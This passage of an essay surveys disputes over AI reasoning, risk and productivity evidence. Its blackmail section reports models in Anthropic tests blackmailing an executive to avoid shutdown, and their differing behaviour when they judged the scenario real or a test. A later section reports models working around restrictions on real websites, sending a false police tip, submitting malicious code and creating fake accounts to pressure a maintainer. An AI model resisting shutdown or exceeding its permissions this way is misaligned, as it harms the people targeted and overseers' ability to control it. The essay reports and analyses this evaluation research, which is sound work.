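Later work mostly supports a narrow version of Apple's finding. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system of language models that completed a 20-disk tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves, by splitting the task into tiny steps and having models vote on each one. But *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) still found sharp failures in newer models, including GPT-5 Pro, when they had to track a long puzzle themselves. In the spring of 2026 Marcus claimed vindication for Apple in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic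 AI*, citing a Tufts University study of robots. In the study, a hybrid of a neural network and a conventional planning program solved a three-block Hanoi task in 95% of attempts, against 34% for the best purely neural model. The result favours hybrids, but it is weak evidence about the reasoning of large language models, because the study's neural models were for controlling robots.

### Do models reason?

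The broader claim, that language models cannot really reason, became untenable on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that it is correct.

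Aaronson (2026) used the ethicists' old phrase ironically in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Many people on social media took the headline literally and attacked him for belittling the machines.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" and compared it to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which did not generalize to much else. He stressed that a brilliant mathematician had guided the work for months, and that a proof, unlike a business plan, can be checked in Lean. Alpöge gave Claude more credit, writing that he steered the two of them to the right setting but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

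Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted Marcus's point about checking but drew the opposite lesson. In a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argued that such methods should work for anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. He also pointed out that a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof around 2035.

The puzzle results and the proof are more compatible than either side's account suggests. In Apple's experiment, one wrong move ruined the attempt, and no one told the model about the error. The proof checker Lean rejects a faulty step, so the model can try again. A system that produces good ideas but also makes mistakes will therefore do badly on the puzzles and well on proofs checked by Lean.

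Some critics have since moved from questioning whether AI can reason to questioning whether people can understand its results. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be something people can share and learn from, so a text nobody can follow does not count as one. Readers do have a problem, because the written version would run to about 60,000 pages, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. (Alpöge had first said 250,000, a figure Marcus repeated, and later admitted it was a joke.) But De Toffoli and Duede's argument is about what mathematics is for, and no longer gives a reason to doubt that a machine can find something new and true.

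### Anthropic's staged blackmail

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of 16 leading models. In the best-known test, a model managed email for an invented company and read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic called another test, in which a model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert, "extremely contrived". When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the models behaved harmlessly with one exception.

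Anthropic had mentioned the blackmail a month earlier in the safety report for Claude Opus 4, and the programmer Simon Willison noted that it "attracted a lot of media attention". The press mostly described a machine fighting for its life. Safety advocates saw in the blackmail the self-preservation that their theory of instrumental convergence predicts. Anthropic had also written that it knew of no such case in real use, but few retellings included that sentence, which *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces.

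David Sacks, who led the criticism from the other side, called the study irresponsible on television in April 2026 (Fox Business' *Expert rips 'irresponsible' AI study over blackmail scenarios*). According to AllMind's summary of the story, he said that the researchers had to rewrite the prompt more than 200 times to get the result, and that nobody had seen such behaviour in the real world.

Sacks had a point about the percentages. If researchers adjust a scenario until models misbehave, the 96% describes that scenario and not the chance that an office assistant will turn on its boss. But safety researchers didn't need the figure to be a forecast. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* (2025), which appeared on the same day as Anthropic's study, defended tests of this kind. Even if it takes many attempts to make a model misbehave, the test shows that the model can do so, though not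 how often it will in ordinary use.

Critics also suspected that the models knew the scenario was staged. Anthropic had checked this by asking Claude to consider whether it was in a test. Claude attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. If Claude's written statements about its beliefs were accurate, it was not simply acting out a role.

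In May 2026 Anthropic published an explanation that was slightly embarrassing for its own side. It believed the blackmail came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). Showing Claude examples of good behaviour had not been enough to stop the blackmail, and teaching it why blackmail was wrong had worked better. Anthropic said that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had blackmailed anyone in the test. The Next Web (2026) repeated in its report that the blackmail had occurred in a deliberately constrained simulation.

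The argument then changed because AI models had acted on real websites. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had done things nobody intended on outside sites, including some run by American government agencies, during evaluations and internal work. In most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, Haiku 4.5, which had passed the blackmail test, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. That month Britain's AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with safeguards against hacking turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

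All these cases differ from the staged office scene, because the models were trying to finish a task and nobody had threatened to replace them. Sacks was therefore right that the scene was a poor picture of what would go wrong, but he was wrong if he meant that models misbehave only when researchers coax them into it. The British institute later reran its scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks did not fall, which is evidence against the view that models do harm only because they believe it is a game.

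### METR's slow programmers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran the trial for METR and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers to complete 246 real tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Random assignment matters because people who choose when to use AI tend to use it on the tasks it suits.

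The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The estimate was rough because there were so few programmers, and the plausible range ran from 2% to 39% longer.

Sceptics cited the 19% slowdown as proof that the industry's productivity claims were an illusion. Enthusiasts replied that the programmers hadn't learned to use the tools. Emmett Shear, who briefly headed OpenAI in 2023, complained that the trial mainly measured beginners. More than half of the participants had never used Cursor, and the one person with more than 50 hours of experience did get faster, though one person is too few to establish a learning curve. Becker and colleagues had cautioned that the result might not apply to most programmers, to unfamiliar code or to later tools, and they listed about twenty features of their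 setting that could have contributed to it.

METR also had no obvious reason to want this result, because much of the safety camp's alarm depends on AI speeding up software work, especially research on AI.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, but the uncertainty range for each figure included no effect. METR trusted neither figure because the tasks that gained most from AI were probably missing. Some people had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI on half their tasks, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR thought the true speed-up was likely larger and decided to redesign the experiment. By November 2026 it was reporting that models usually matched or beat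 the skilled people it had tested on coding tasks.

The 19% figure therefore describes a few months of early 2025, and quoting it as current is wrong. The gap between perceived and measured speed may last longer. Experienced people misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points, so a company can't learn by asking its staff whether AI has made them faster.

### An experiment in changing minds

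These disputes took place in public, where conceding a point is embarrassing. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, tried a quieter method called adversarial collaboration. It recruited 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI. The concerned participants were all specialists in relevant fields, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. Over about eight weeks they studied and discussed the other side's arguments and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds.

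| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Both groups moved only slightly toward each other. After two months, the concerned participants still thought a catastrophe was more than 150 times as likely as the sceptics did.

The Forecasting Research Institute then looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers ought to shift people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap by about one percentage point. Even that may be optimistic, because the question was hard to define precisely. A reader of the institute's summary on LessWrong asked whether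 it meant a program that restarts itself when someone deletes a copy, or one that can break into secure computing centres, which is far harder.

The groups were much closer when the institute asked about a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes. Sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned participants at 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) emphasized that some people who dismiss the danger this century still think it is real. Much of the disagreement is about how quickly the world can change.

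The experiment had only twenty-two participants, and the institute chose them because they disagreed, so they probably resemble the two ends of the debate more than its middle. It also took place before the worst of the public quarrel. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), a version published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, has a subtitle about the limits of adversarial collaboration.

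### What the arguments turn on

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied disagreements about AI without the participants' cooperation. They used AI models to extract guests' conclusions about AI, and the premises behind them, from transcripts of 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast recorded between 2018 and 2026. The models extracted 1,943 conclusions, then paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments, found where they contradicted each other, and identified the contradictions that gave rise to the rest. These "root" disagreements might concern facts, forecasts, causes, values or definitions.

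| Root disagreements about | Extinction | Jobs | AI companions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% | 33.4% |

The rest are about definitions. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable and largely agree about what AI can do today. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and good systems to keep bad ones in check. Yampolskiy thinks that systems will modify themselves and that there is no second attempt after a fatal mistake.

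The debate about AI companions is different because more evidence will not settle it. When the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman disagreed with the founder of a chatbot company, he doubted that a machine's companionship is what lonely people need, but he didn't dispute her evidence that chatbots reduce loneliness. More evidence may also fail to settle many other questions that ethicists raise about AI in daily life.

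Fridman invites many engineers and scientists to his podcast, who tend to argue about mechanisms, and few of the people who lose benefits or jobs because of an algorithm. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but they did not check the later judgments of where two arguments conflict. Koçak and colleagues also point out that they studied the reasons people give for a view, which may not be the reasons people hold it.

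### Agreement about the next few years

Opponents have made more progress when they set the distant future aside. In April 2025 the essay *AI 2027* described machines that automate AI research and soon surpass people at everything, while another essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expected AI to spread slowly, as electricity did. At a two-day workshop at a Washington research centre that July, members of both teams looked for strong disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, found none.

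Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team wrote up 11 points of agreement that November in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who had brought them together. Both teams thought that AI would be at least as important as the internet, that nobody had solved alignment, and that AI should not control critical systems. They wanted developers to be open about safety, with outside audits and protection for whistleblowers, and they thought a secret, rapid leap in AI's abilities would be dangerous. The agreement was substantial, given that Narayanan and Kapoor had criticized the pause letter in 2023 and the *AI 2027* team included some of the most worried people in the field.

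Both teams also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science". Little more than a year after they made this prediction, AI had produced a string of mathematical discoveries. The prediction already looks much too cautious, though one can object that Alpöge guided Claude or that mathematics isn't science.

Narayanan and Kapoor did not resolve their main disagreement with the *AI 2027* team. They think building a machine able to do everything people do would require slow feedback from the real world, while the team thinks progress could accelerate sharply once AI automates research. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published in the same year, has a section on why a middle ground is hard to find and another on how hard it is to understand one worldview while committed to another.

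Governments have tried something similar on a larger scale. The International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned after its 2023 summit and Yoshua Bengio chairs, summarizes the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how to reduce them. The first full edition, published in January 2025, drew on 96 experts. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated an advisory panel. The report's senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell from the safety side, but also Narayanan and Alondra Nelson. The report covered bias, privacy, jobs and the environment as well as biological weapons and loss of control.

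The experts described their disagreements and made no policy recommendations. Some thought large-scale harms such as loss of control were decades away, while others thought they could come within a few years. This approach kept nearly everyone's support, but it also let each side quote only the views it liked.

Politics affected the reception of the International AI Safety Report more than its contents did. The first edition came out days before JD Vance dismissed the subject of AI safety in Paris. The second, which involved more than 100 experts, followed in February 2026, and the United States declined to endorse it, although Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, told TIME that American officials had commented on earlier drafts. A report of this kind works best when the most important government accepts it as a starting point, and in this case that was the United States, where most of the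 leading AI companies are based.

In RAND's *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) propose two goals that supporters of rival strategies for advanced AI might share. One is a society in which people keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and the other is enough stability between rival powers to build that society. Few people will object to either goal, perhaps because the hard choices come later.

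### Loyalty or different starting points?

Group loyalty may be one reason intelligent people who have heard each other's arguments remain so far apart. It explains much of how people treated the three findings. Enthusiasts shared a rebuttal to Apple without checking its arithmetic, and Marcus treated a study of robots as vindication. Most people who cited METR's 19% or Anthropic's 96% chose the number that suited them and left out the conditions attached to it.

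Loyalty is a less convincing explanation for the disagreement among experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, who had no audience to please and spent weeks considering the other side's case. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in a passage excerpted by Ethical Psychology, concluded that neither missing information nor lack of exposure to other views could explain the gap, since the collaboration provided plenty of both information and contact with opposing views. Loyalty may also influence people in private, but people acting out of loyalty would not be expected to agree with their opponents on 11 points or to publish a trial that undercut their own fears.

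The alternative is that people start with different ideas of how the world works and interpret evidence honestly in that light. Suppose both groups in the study see the same alarming event and agree that it is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it is not. The concerned participants start at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the event raises their odds to 10 to 4, or 71%. The sceptics start at 0.12% and rise to about 1.2%. Both groups have reasoned correctly, and the gap between them has grown from 20 points to 70. Bringing the sceptics up to 20% would take evidence about 200 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not.

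This seems to me the better explanation for the careful people, and loyalty the better one for the public shouting.

It fits the findings of Koçak and colleagues, who traced the extinction debate mainly to disagreements about forecasts and causes. But they warn that such disagreements may become conflicts of identity, and a person who has defended a forecast in public for years may find it hard to tell the two apart.

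The best test is whether people change their minds when their own stated conditions come true. The *AI 2027* team deserves some credit, because between April and November 2025 its three members moved their median dates for human-level AI from 2028, 2031 and 2031 to 2030, 2035 and 2033 after events had gone more slowly than they expected. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI began to improve itself recursively. Amodei says AI has now begun to do so, but most of the evidence is inside the companies, so Narayanan and Kapoor cannot yet check his claim.
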